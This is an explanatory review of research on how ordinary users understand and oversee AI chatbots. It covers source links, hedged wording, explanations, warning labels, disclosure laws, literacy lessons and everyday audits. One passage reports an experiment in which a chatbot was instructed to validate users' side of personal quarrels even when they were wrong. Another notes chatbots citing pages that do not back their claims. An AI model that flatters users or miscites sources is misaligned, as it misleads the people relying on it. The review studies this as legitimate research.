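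Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source, while 45 clicked in all four tasks that offered any. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the correct answer 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had links but did not click. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not have caused the whole difference. Clicking also seems to depend on the setting. In an earlier part of the research, 16 people who used ChatGPT while thinking aloud to an interviewer opened sources at a rate of 63.8 per cent, compared with 25.8 per cent in the online experiment.

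Sources also raised participants' confidence in their final answers even when Theta was wrong, from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. The researchers used real and relevant pages, but chatbots sometimes cite pages that do not support their claims, as Copilot did with the training course Sage & Thyme. Links to such pages could therefore increase trust in wrong answers, particularly among the many people who don't open them.

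Contradictions had the opposite effect. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Participants gave the correct answer 30.3 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7 per cent when it did not. Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have differed in other ways. The researchers suggest software that detects contradictions and highlights them for users.

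Highlighting a contradiction in a chatbot's answer could help people catch the error without correcting their beliefs about how the chatbot works. For example, a person who notices that 213 million is not two-thirds of 430 million can reject the answer and still believe that the chatbot looked it up in a faulty database.

### Confident wording

A chatbot can also signal doubt through its wording, by saying "I think it's" instead of "It's definitely". In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied how such wording works outside English. They first had three models answer multiple-choice questions in five languages and express a degree of certainty with each answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o was wrong in about 15 per cent of the answers it worded most confidently.

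The researchers then recruited bilingual people, 45 for each of French, German and Japanese, and gave them hard geography questions in English and the other language. Participants saw only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer. They relied on strongly confident openings 66.3 per cent of the time in English, 54.5 per cent in French, 61.9 per cent in German and 78.9 per cent in Japanese.

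Speakers customarily hedge more in Japanese than in English, and GPT-4o did too, using cautious wording in 59 per cent of its Japanese answers. The extra hedging may not protect readers, because people who read hedges all the time give them less weight. The bilingual participants relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. A phrase that makes an English reader cautious can therefore have much less effect when translated.

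To estimate how often people would rely on confident but wrong answers, Rathi and colleagues multiplied the rate at which people relied on confident wording by the rate at which confident answers were wrong. For GPT-4o, the result was 7.5 per cent in English and 11.7 per cent in Japanese (0.789 × 0.149). The two rates come from separate experiments with different questions, so the product is an estimate, not a count of people who accepted wrong answers.

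The study measured reliance and did not test a remedy, but its results suggest that hedged wording would improve appropriate reliance only if the model hedged more when it was likely to be wrong. Hedging makes people rely less on an answer, so a model that hedges regardless of accuracy lowers trust in good and bad answers alike. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it sounded sure, and two versions of Meta's Llama model were about equally accurate however they sounded. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Simply removing the confident phrases would not help, because earlier research found that people rely on a plain answer even more than on one that includes "definitely".

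### Explanations that feel like understanding

A chatbot's explanation can give reasons for believing its answer, or it can describe how the model produced the answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates three qualities that people easily confuse. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a reader, useful if it helps the reader reach a goal such as a correct decision, and faithful if it reflects what the model computed. Reading an explanation is enough to judge its plausibility but not its faithfulness.

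In a think-aloud study by Kim and colleagues, nine of the 16 participants took ChatGPT's explanations as at least a roughly faithful account of how it had reached its answers. The step-by-step layout convinced some of them, and the sources convinced others. Three participants who knew a lot about language models rejected the idea, and one of them said that ChatGPT's training had taught it to give answers that look like explanations. An ordinary explanation can thus encourage a false theory of the system even when all its claims about the subject are true.

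*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation. In each version of the test, 25 high-school graduates judged whether an AI had correctly answered each of eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a difficult Indian entrance exam. The AI got four right and four wrong. Participants earned a small bonus for judging well.

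One group saw only the answer. A second saw the reasoning trace, the text that a model writes before its final answer, and a third saw a summary of that trace, which is closer to what the main chatbots display. A fourth group saw an argument for the answer, and a fifth saw arguments for and against it. A different model wrote these arguments afterwards. The last column of the table shows how often participants thought the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer.

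| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Felt it helped them understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that reasoning traces, summaries and one-sided arguments all create false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. False trust was highest, at 47.3 per cent, in the group that saw no explanation, and between 40.9 and 43.9 per cent in the others. Reasoning traces made people accept more right answers and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Only the one-sided argument led people to accept more wrong answers than no explanation did,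 by about four in a hundred, a difference that could easily be chance.

The last column gives better support for the researchers' worry. Participants most often felt that they understood how the AI had reached its answer when they read the one-sided argument, although a different model had written it after the answer was produced. They found the reasoning trace least helpful, although it was the only text from the model's own work on the problem. Even a trace may not faithfully record what the model computed. Among participants who read the traces, a stronger feeling of understanding went with worse judgment. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers and judged 55.8 per cent correctly, compared with 35.6 per cent and 66.7 per cent when they did not.

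Showing arguments for and against the answer worked best. Participants who saw them relied on the AI more appropriately than people who saw only the answer, accepting more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. The groups were small, so a larger study would have to confirm this. For 72.4 per cent of the answers, participants who read the arguments also felt they had learned how the AI worked out its solution. The arguments gave them a reason to doubt the answer but could not show how the AI had reached it, because another model wrote them afterwards.

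## Can notices, laws or lessons correct a mistaken belief?

A company can also tell people how its product works, a government can require it to, and a school can teach the subject. These explanations help only if people understand them, believe them, and remember them when they read an AI's answer.

### What explanations taught about a feed and a grade

*Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency* (Rader, Cotter and Cho, 2018) reports an online experiment that gave people different explanations of Facebook's News Feed. Every explanation made participants more aware of how the feed works and helped them judge whether it was biased and whether they could control what they saw. The explanations were less helpful for judging whether the feed's choices were correct or its behaviour sensible and consistent.

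A notice therefore seems to work best on people who don't know that a process exists. One sentence might have corrected the 25 people in Eslami's study who thought Facebook showed them everything. But to judge whether Facebook was right to hide a friend's post, people had to see the post, which FeedVis let them do.

Too much explanation can also reduce people's trust in a system. Kizilcec (2016) found this in *How Much Information?*, a study of an online course where students marked each other's essays and software adjusted the marks for harsh or lenient graders. Kizilcec randomly gave 103 learners one of three notices with their final grade. The shortest stated only that this was the grade they had received from their peers. A longer one explained the adjustment, and the longest also showed each original mark and how the software had changed it. Learners then answered questions about their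 understanding of the grading, its fairness and accuracy, and their trust in their peers, and Kizilcec averaged their answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

| Notice | Trust when the grade was about as expected | Trust when it was more than two points lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Explanation of the adjustment | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Explanation and all the marks | 3.89 | 2.77 |

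Explanations clearly affected only the disappointed learners, who trusted the system most when they got the middle notice. Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures in the fullest notice either confused them or reminded them of the unwelcome grade. The groups were small, and the study measured how well people felt they understood the grading, not whether they did. The one-sentence notice encouraged a mistake, because it left out the adjustment and many learners already believed that their grades were simple averages. Learners who got this notice along with the grade they expected had no complaint, so a company that cares only about trust has little reason to correct satisfied users.

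### Warnings that a chatbot can be wrong

The most common notice on a chatbot is a line such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared it with fuller warnings in an experiment with 500 American adults. One group of 116 saw only the usual line, under five sample conversations about health. The other 384 first read cards that each described a risk and gave an example of a bad answer. Some read about the risks of language models in general and others about risks in health. About half also got cards on how the models work, such as that they generate text by probability and often can't trace a claim to its source.

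People who read the cards trusted chatbots less with health questions (2.73 versus 3.13 on a five-point scale). The cards about health lowered trust more than the general ones. But readers felt no surer about when to use a chatbot. The cards on how models work had no significant effect on trust or on how sure readers felt about when to use a chatbot.

Before the experiment, participants answered two questions testing their knowledge of AI. In the group that saw only the usual line, those who knew least trusted chatbots most and were most confident that they knew when to rely on one. Their greater trust fits Tully and colleagues' finding that people who know less about AI are keener to use it. The cards brought the least informed participants' trust closer to that of better-informed people. Zhou and colleagues call this a correction, but they did not test whether anyone became better at telling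 good answers from bad ones.

Some readers of the cards also drew new false conclusions. After seeing an example in which a chatbot mentioned a user's age, one participant inferred that the chatbot was "collecting data unknowingly". Another participant took a privacy example as proof that AI could pull up a real person's medical records. Others thought the examples were unrealistic because their own chatbot did better, which one attributed to paying $20 a month for it. Many planned to verify important information, but they rarely wrote what they would check or how.

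A warning can also change what people think of a chatbot without changing the chatbot's influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel from their own lives. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified. Some people saw no label, while others saw a banner throughout the conversation saying that the chatbot was AI, or that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A third version of the banner added that this behavior harms people's relationships and well-being.

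The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings lowered trust in the chatbot by roughly a tenth to a fifth of a standard deviation, but people who saw them were about as convinced that they had been in the right, and about as willing to apologise, as people who saw no label. The experiment can't rule out a very small effect. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through the feeling of being understood, which none of the labels reduced. People can know that a chatbot flatters its users and still enjoy its agreement, just as they respond to compliments they know are insincere.

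Some people may even read a disclaimer as a recommendation. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports that one of 52 survey respondents had more confidence in an AI because its disclaimer made it seem aware of its limits. This is weak evidence, and the survey's main measure had a problem, since people rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 when there was one.

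Experiments that measure what people do with an answer give a more mixed picture. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer difficult logic questions and estimate the number of beans or sweets in photographs of jars. Participants answered once alone and again after seeing advice from a chatbot, some of it wrong. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it. On the logic questions, this group followed more of the good advice and less of the bad. On the jars, the reminder brought no such improvement. One likely reason is that people can check a logical argument by rereading it but can't verify an estimate from a photograph. The median participant finished in under ten minutes, so the study could not show whether people would stop noticing a reminder they saw every day.

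The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites Bo and colleagues' experiment as the best evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues' results support that claim better, because Bo and colleagues did not measure awareness, and their reminder changed behaviour on one of the tasks.

General appeals for scepticism can do harm. In an experiment reported by TRR 318, a German research centre, Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau gave people AI advice on classifying images and made the advice worse as the session went on. Urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

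Warnings tailored to the answer look more promising. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025), when an answer contained many false statements, people who saw a tailored warning responded correctly 81 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for people who saw a standard warning. They also rated their trust in the system 0.67 points higher on a five-point scale. A warning can make people more careful with bad answers without making them distrust the system. But a provider can tailor warnings only if its software can tell which answers are doubtful, and if the software misses an error, the lack of a warning may reassure the reader.

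### Why people still think their phones are listening

Many people believe, despite repeated denials, that their phones listen to conversations so that companies can choose advertisements. Someone might mention tents to a friend and see an advertisement for tents the next morning. Facebook denied listening in this way in 2016, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, denied it again before the US Senate in 2018. That year, researchers at Northeastern University reported that they had examined more than 17,000 Android apps and found no evidence that any secretly switched on the microphone to send out recordings. In October 2025, the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, published another denial.

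Coincidences keep seeming to confirm the belief that advertisers listen to people's conversations. Suppose someone sees 50 advertisements a day, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of matching something they talked about that day. They will see about three startling matches a month (50 × 30 ÷ 500) and will probably forget the other 1,497 advertisements.

Many matches between conversations and advertisements are also more than chance. Advertisers can draw on a person's searches, purchases and location, and on what similar people do. Someone who talks about tents at dinner may have browsed camping sites beforehand, which prompted both the conversation and the advertisement. The theory correctly predicts that topics of conversation will turn up in advertisements, but for the wrong reason, much like the valve theory of the thermostat.

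Telling users "We don't listen" doesn't explain why they saw an ad for a tent, so it gives them no alternative to their own theory. Facebook offered a button labelled "Why am I seeing this?", but Privacy International's *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* describes controlled advertising campaigns in which researchers found that Facebook's explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. A user who pressed the button and got a vague answer still had no better explanation for the ad.

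The denials also come from companies that profit from advertising, and the belief has some basis in related events. In 2025 Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle claims that its assistant, Siri, had switched on by accident and recorded private conversations, though it denied wrongdoing. In the same month as Mosseri's denial, Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, said it would use what people type or say to its AI assistant to personalise advertisements. Talking to an assistant on purpose is different from being overheard, but a suspicious user could easily miss the difference.

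Google's denials about Gmail and Gemini had a similar weakness, and the rumour returned within months. A better reply would have started with the scanning people had noticed.

### What the law makes companies tell people

Few laws require a company to correct its users' beliefs, and most require it to display or publish particular facts. The table lists the rules most relevant to these beliefs, as of December 2026.

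| Rule | What it requires | Whom it reaches | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Organisations that provide or use AI systems must attend to the AI literacy of their staff | Employees and others who operate the systems for them | February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious; those who publish deepfakes must disclose that they are artificial | Users and audiences | August 2026 |
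| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they trained on | Anyone who looks it up | August 2025 for new models, August 2027 for older ones |
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI must post documentation of their training data on their websites | Anyone who looks it up | January 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots must disclose that they are AI if a reasonable person could be misled | Users, with regular reminders for minors | January 2026 |

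The European Union amended its AI Act in 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The law entered into force on 27 July and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month. The European Commission had also proposed replacing the Act's literacy duty with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage literacy training. Under either wording, the training is for people who work with AI systems, such as a nurse who uses a chatbot on the ward, and not for a patient who uses one at home.

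The European training summaries follow a template that the Commission published in July 2025. A provider must describe its main kinds of source, name the websites from which it collected the most material, and state whether it trained on users' conversations with its models and whether it used data from its other services. The last answer is directly relevant to rumours like the one about Gmail, and a company that gives a false answer risks a penalty.

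But the Act's preamble describes the summary mainly as a tool for people with a legal interest, such as copyright holders. A photographer can look for the site that hosts her pictures, but a chatbot user has to know that the summary exists, find the one for the right model and relate a general statement about user data to their own messages. Even then, they can't learn from the summary whether a particular message was in the training data.

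California's AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop a system, including where they came from, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, and when the developer collected them. This summary could settle whether a company used personal information, but it would not correct a mistaken idea of how the system uses its data. Someone who thinks that an image generator pastes together stored pictures could mistake the listed picture collections for a library that the generator searches.

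No published experiment appears to have tested whether lay readers understand either kind of summary. Researchers could give chatbot users one of the summaries, then ask whether the chatbot consults the listed sources when it answers and whether it could repeat something they had typed.

The required disclosure that a chatbot is AI at least reaches users while they are using the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues name SB 243 among the measures based on the idea that labels protect people, and their plain label made no difference. But their participants presumably already knew they were talking to a machine, while the law is meant for people who think a human is answering. The Searchlight poll found a few such people, and the label might correct their mistake. Everyone else already knows what the label says and can agree with it while holding any of the other mistaken theories about chatbots.

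### Lessons about how a chatbot works

A lesson allows more time than a notice to replace one theory with another, but the shortest lessons about chatbots have had disappointing results. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. The lesson explained that ChatGPT is a statistical model trained to predict the next token, described its limitations and gave tips for using it. The other text only introduced ChatGPT in general terms. The students then did eight mathematical puzzles, deciding for each whether to use a recommendation from ChatGPT. Half of the recommendations were wrong.

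| | Read the lesson | Read the general text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong recommendation | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected a right recommendation | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The small drop in accepting wrong recommendations could easily be due to chance, but the rise in rejecting right ones was statistically significant. Students who had read the lesson felt they knew more about how ChatGPT works, but overall they decided correctly 57 per cent of the time, compared with 62.5 per cent for the others. The lesson seems to have made them more suspicious without helping them tell which answers were wrong.

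The harm would be greater with a better chatbot. If students behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right nine times out of ten, those who had read the lesson would decide correctly 62 per cent of the time and the others 77 per cent. The study was small and the students read the lesson for only about four minutes, so the exact numbers are unreliable. But the calculation illustrates why lower trust is a poor sign that a lesson has worked.

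Earlier research with other kinds of AI was more encouraging. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment in which Chiang and Yin reduced over-reliance with a short text warning that a model performs worse on unfamiliar data. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes participants in that research as more discerning, relying on models that performed well and withholding trust when results were doubtful, and concludes that literacy recalibrates trust. This may be true of a warning that names the situation in which a model fails. The Estonian lesson described limitations more generally, and its readers did not feel significantly better informed about them than the other group.

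In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people role-played a language model's training. Afterwards they rated their own AI literacy higher than a control group of 133 did (55.22 against 51.44), though the Rutgers poll gave reason to doubt such self-ratings. Their trust in AI fell from 5.13 to 4.70, but the control group's fell almost as much, from 4.91 to 4.54, perhaps because the material for both groups covered the limits of AI. Learning how a model is trained therefore seems to have had little to do with the loss of trust.

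A two-hour workshop at a French middle school had better results. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (*Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, 2026) compared 76 pupils who attended it with 40 who did not, nearly all aged 13 to 15. The workshop explained how language models generate text and why they fail. Pupils also practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, judging the answer, and asking again. Two days later, both groups did six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information.

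Pupils who had attended the workshop used 51.5 per cent of the poor prompts unchanged, compared with 66.7 per cent in the other group. Both groups treated the good prompts similarly, so the workshop pupils had become more discriminating, not just more suspicious. After using a poor prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 27.9 per cent for the other pupils. They also judged more accurately whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and got modestly better marks on the problems.

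Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable rather than at random, and left out 27 workshop pupils who missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The workshop's advantage over the Estonian text may have come from the explanation, the practice or the extra time, and the study can't separate them.

Some lessons succeed by teaching people what to do, with little explanation of how the AI works. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, tested a short animation and a set of images in a randomised trial with 592 Australian adults who had not been to university. On a five-point scale, people's intention to ask ChatGPT about riskier health problems was about 2.4 after the animation and 2.7 after the images, compared with 3.1 in the control group. The lessons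 also increased people's knowledge of ChatGPT and lowered their trust in it, but did not change their willingness to ask lower-risk questions.

The lessons gave people rules they could use at once. Sydney Health Literacy Lab's *What's the best way to use ChatGPT for health questions?* advises them not to ask for a diagnosis from symptoms, and says they can ask for a plain summary of text from a source they trust. Someone could follow both rules while still believing that ChatGPT looks its answers up. The trial measured what people intended to do, though, and someone with a worrying symptom may forget the animation.

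It is not known whether any of these gains last. The French pupils took their test two days after the workshop, and Clerc and colleagues call for longer studies. The Estonian students began their puzzles minutes after reading, and Zhou and colleagues showed people their warnings only once. Kempton's interviewee Bill forgot his improved theory of the thermostat within months, so these gains may also fade. People use chatbots far more often than they think about thermostats, which gives them more chances both to practise a new theory and to fall back on an old habit that seems to work.

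### When a correct lesson misleads

A correct account of a language model can also give students a wrong idea of the product. The Estonian lesson correctly taught that ChatGPT predicts the next token, but a student could understandably conclude that a word predictor can't do mathematics and reject a correct solution. Puppart and Aru did not ask whether this is why the students rejected so many correct solutions, so the reason is uncertain. The conclusion doesn't follow, as Lin shows for the autocomplete slogan, and it becomes less accurate as chatbots improve. ChatGPT failed some of these puzzles in 2024, but a pupil who learned from this that chatbots are bad at school mathematics would be wrong about current ones.

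Official advice can go out of date in the same way. Lin quotes the Association for Psychological Science, which warns authors that some language models train only on material published before a particular date and so give an incomplete picture. The warning is true of a model's weights but misleading for a chatbot that searches the web, because the chatbot's answer depends on what the search found and whether anybody checked it. An author who takes the warning literally may worry about missing recent publications and overlook a source that the chatbot misread.

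The objection is a reason to teach people more than a one-sentence description of chatbots. People who learn only that a chatbot predicts words may underestimate current products, and people who learn only that it can search may trust every quotation it gives.

A lesson could also teach questions instead of a fixed description. To address the confusion about memory, Lin proposes asking where a product stores information and how it reuses it. This question will stay useful when products change, but users can't answer it from a general lesson. They have to open each chatbot's settings and read the provider's current explanation.

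## What can ordinary users oversee?

Reading a provider's explanation is a small part of lay oversight. Users can also check answers, control their data, notice patterns of harm, report faults, and take part in audits or rule-making. These tasks depend on different beliefs, and users can observe far more in some than in others.

| Task | What the user needs to believe | What the user can observe |
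|---|---|---|
| Checking an answer | A fluent answer can be false, even if it names an authority | The answer, its links, and other sources |
| Controlling one's data | The chat log, stored notes and training are separate | Settings, visible chats and visible notes |
| Noticing a pattern of harm | A fault may affect other people more, or less, than oneself | One's own results and whatever others publish |
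| Reporting a fault | Correcting a chatbot in one conversation does not correct it for everyone | The report form, and sometimes a reply |
| Joining an audit or helping to make rules | People at a company chose much of what the product does | Answers to test questions, and published documents |

### Checking an answer

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, measured how often people question chatbots in real conversations. They collected 489,283 answers, mostly from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, each with the user's next message. Some came from conversations that people had shared publicly, and the rest from ChatGPT users who had agreed to take part in research. In 368,644 cases, the chatbot had made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's reply engaged with it. A language model sorted these replies, and in 28.7 per cent of them the user asked for support,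 as in "Are you sure?", or disputed the answer, while in the rest the user carried on.

Users questioned answers much more in some conversations than in others. Among the 18,847 conversations with at least five such exchanges, in the most sceptical tenth users questioned about 70 per cent of the answers or more. Conversations that began with a request for technical help fell into this group more often (14.0 per cent) than those that began with a writing task (5.2 per cent). One plausible reason is that users learn at once that technical advice was bad when their program crashes, but get no comparable signal when a paragraph is weak.

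The 28.7 per cent is not the share of answers that people verify, because someone who silently compared an answer with a leaflet counts as having accepted it, and someone who gave up after a bad answer does not appear. People who share their conversations may also differ from those who don't. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the model's labels for sceptical replies, but nobody measured how many such replies the model missed.

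The answers gave users little to check. Biswas and Lin found language that appealed to research, reports or experts in 31.9 per cent of answers, but a web address in only 1.33 per cent. Their software overcounted the appeals, and a rough correction reduces the ratio of appeals to web addresses from 24 to 1 to about 16 to 1. The saved conversations may also lack source panels that users saw on screen. Even so, a phrase such as "according to the official notice" can mislead someone who thinks chatbots look up their answers, because it suggests the chatbot has consulted the notice.

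The lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* learned that a chatbot's assurance is no substitute for an outside source. This is much easier to learn than how a model predicts text.

### Controlling one's data

Users control their data most reliably before they press Enter, because what happens afterwards doesn't depend on them alone. Almost all of the 19 ChatGPT users Zhang and colleagues interviewed took some precaution of their own. Many also believed they had to give up privacy to get useful help, and one called the exchange "a fair game". The researchers disagree, citing the option to opt out of training, which few users know about and whose design discourages its use (a dark pattern).

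Even users' control over what they type can weaken during a conversation. The researchers read 200 shared ChatGPT conversations closely and found that some users gradually revealed more sensitive information because ChatGPT asked for it. People whom users mention have even less control. A doctor whose name and email address appear in a patient's chat can't change the settings or delete the chat, and probably doesn't know it exists.

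### Noticing a pattern of harm

Ordinary users have sometimes found serious faults that a company's own tests missed. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) use the title phrase to describe how people detect, understand and question a system's harmful behaviour while using it normally. They collected 15 cases and examined four in detail.

The best-known case began on Twitter in September 2020. A user posted a wide picture of himself and a Black colleague side by side, and Twitter's automatic preview cropped the colleague out. He swapped their positions and got the same result. Others then tried their own pictures. One person put the American politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that the reason might be McConnell's red tie, since Obama's was blue,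 so the tester swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell.

Twitter had said that it tested the cropping model for bias before using it. After the public tests, it promised to rely less on the model and to give users more control over their pictures.

The theory about the ties was wrong but useful, because it predicted something people could test in public. Shen and colleagues argue that folk theories provide such predictions in many everyday audits, and that users can find harmful behaviour regardless of how much they know about the underlying algorithm. A folk theory can therefore help with oversight even if it is false, provided its holders look for results that would count against it.

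Experts can miss such faults. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* describes a product team that spent months looking for gender and racial bias in its image-captioning software, but learned only after release that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". According to *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022), expert audits can fail because the auditors lack the relevant cultural knowledge, or because a harm arises only when people use a system in ways the auditors did not foresee.

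The 15 cases are weaker evidence about people without special training. The researchers started from well-known cases and found more by searching the news and social media, so audits that nobody noticed are missing. In nine of the 15, a researcher, programmer, engineer or technology entrepreneur made the first discovery or built the tool that others used. An audit's success also depended on how much attention it got. When a Twitter user pointed out in 2019 that a preview had cropped out two women's heads but neither of the men's, few people joined in and little came of it.

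Public attention doesn't show that a theory is right, either. Small business owners believed that the review site Yelp hid their good reviews if they refused to buy advertising. They compared cases on Yelp's own forum, and the dispute led to almost 700 lawsuits, none of them successful. Guests who gave a hotel the worst possible marks on the travel site Booking.com found that it still calculated a score of 2.5 out of 10. Anyone could confirm this, but the guests had no forum in which to discuss it, and their discovery got little publicity. Booking.com did eventually lower the minimum score to 1.

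Shen and colleagues distinguish faults that a single example can establish from faults that require a comparison. When Google Photos labelled a programmer's Black friends as "gorillas", one picture was enough to establish the fault, because no photo of a person should get that label. But when the researcher Latanya Sweeney searched for her own name and saw an advertisement suggesting an arrest record, that one result could have been chance, so she had to compare the results for many names associated with Black people and many associated with white people.

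Many faults in generative AI can be found only by comparing outputs, and they are harder to test for than faults in Twitter's previews. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so two people who get different answers have not yet shown that it treats them differently. They would have to ask each question many times and compare how often each answer appears.

### Helping people to compare

*WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that makes such comparisons easier for image generators. It shows the pictures for two prompts side by side, keeps a history of earlier prompts, and offers examples of harmful results that experts have found. Its report form asks what the user saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what a better result would look like. The form addresses a difficulty from the researchers' earlier test with 11 members of the public, who all struggled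 to explain what was wrong with a picture even when they sensed that something was.

Forty-five students at an American university then used the tool for 40 minutes to look for harmful results from Stable Diffusion. One, who came from Pakistan, found nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until they appeared next to those for "Indian people", which were of much better quality. The students filed 164 reports, 74 per cent of which involved comparing prompts. The tool encouraged such comparisons, but the Pakistani student's example shows why they help, since a user who sees only one set of pictures has no standard to judge them by.

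More than two-thirds of the 205 labels the students attached for affected groups were for race or gender. Students who viewed more of the expert examples reported harms at a higher rate, but often submitted close variations on what they had just read. One viewed an example about "unprofessional hairstyles" and immediately reported on "unprofessional head-shots". Examples can therefore help people start but also narrow what they look for, which is a problem if the purpose is to find harms that experts have overlooked.

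The researchers also asked 84 online workers to judge the reports. On average, about 80 per cent of them understood why the reporter considered a result harmful. But in a few cases the research team understood the harm while most of the workers did not, possibly because the reporter belonged to a minority with few members among the workers. A company that used majority votes to filter reports could therefore discard important ones because most voters didn't understand the harm.

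Ten people who evaluate generative AI for a living read the reports and found them useful. Several would prioritize reports that surprised other users, because surprise suggested how the public might react. Deng and colleagues interpret this as a wish to avoid bad publicity, which serves the company first. They also warn that tools like theirs let the company decide whether to act. The study did not compare the students with a team of experts or test whether any company would fix a reported fault.

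Such work takes effort that a report does not show. The students tried about five sets of prompts for each report they filed, so paying people per report would leave most of their work unpaid. AI can do some of this work. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) studied 71 auditors, whose average success in provoking failures rose from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent with AI assistance. However, the auditors often accepted the AI's assessments with little change.

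Taking part in an audit also seems to change what people notice later. Four months afterwards, 15 of the 17 students who answered a follow-up survey said the audit had made them more aware of how generative AI can cause harm, and about half had since looked for bias in AI systems they used. The students who replied may have been the most interested.

### Reporting a fault

User complaints can give a company information that its own models miss. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took 1,000 real conversations in which users objected to an answer. They asked two models to improve the answer, once with the user's objection and once without it. A stronger model then judged whether the new version addressed the objection.

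| Model that revised the answer | Fixed without the objection | Fixed with the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Larger (Gemini 3 Flash) | 70% | 89% |
| Smaller (Qwen3-8B) | 26% | 53% |

A model predictably does better when someone points out the problem. In some cases, only the version written with the objection fixed the problem. When the stronger model compared the two versions in these cases without seeing the objection, it preferred the corrected one only 34 per cent of the time if the larger model had written them, and 54 per cent if the smaller model had. An automatic check of this kind would often have discarded the improvement.

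The paper's title overstates its evidence, because the larger model dealt with 70 per cent of the objections unaided. The judge also counted an answer as fixed if it satisfied the user, who might have been mistaken, and human reviewers agreed only weakly with the judge on the real conversations. But a second experiment had similar results, and there the researchers knew the right answers because they had inserted the errors themselves. In that experiment, the judge preferred the corrected version in 54.6 per cent of such cases for the larger model.

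The second experiment also suggests that users help much more when they can explain an error than when they can only sense it. The smaller model fixed 49.2 per cent of the inserted errors with no help and 59.5 per cent when told only that something was wrong, which is roughly what a thumbs-down conveys. It fixed about 66 per cent when told what the problem was, and 80.8 per cent when told how to fix it.

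Providers still have to recognise a real fault among ordinary complaints. In August and early September 2025, three bugs sometimes worsened the answers of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), users began to complain in early August, but the company found the first reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its own tests did not capture what users were describing. Rules that protect users' data can also make their complaints harder to investigate. Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not sent in as feedback.

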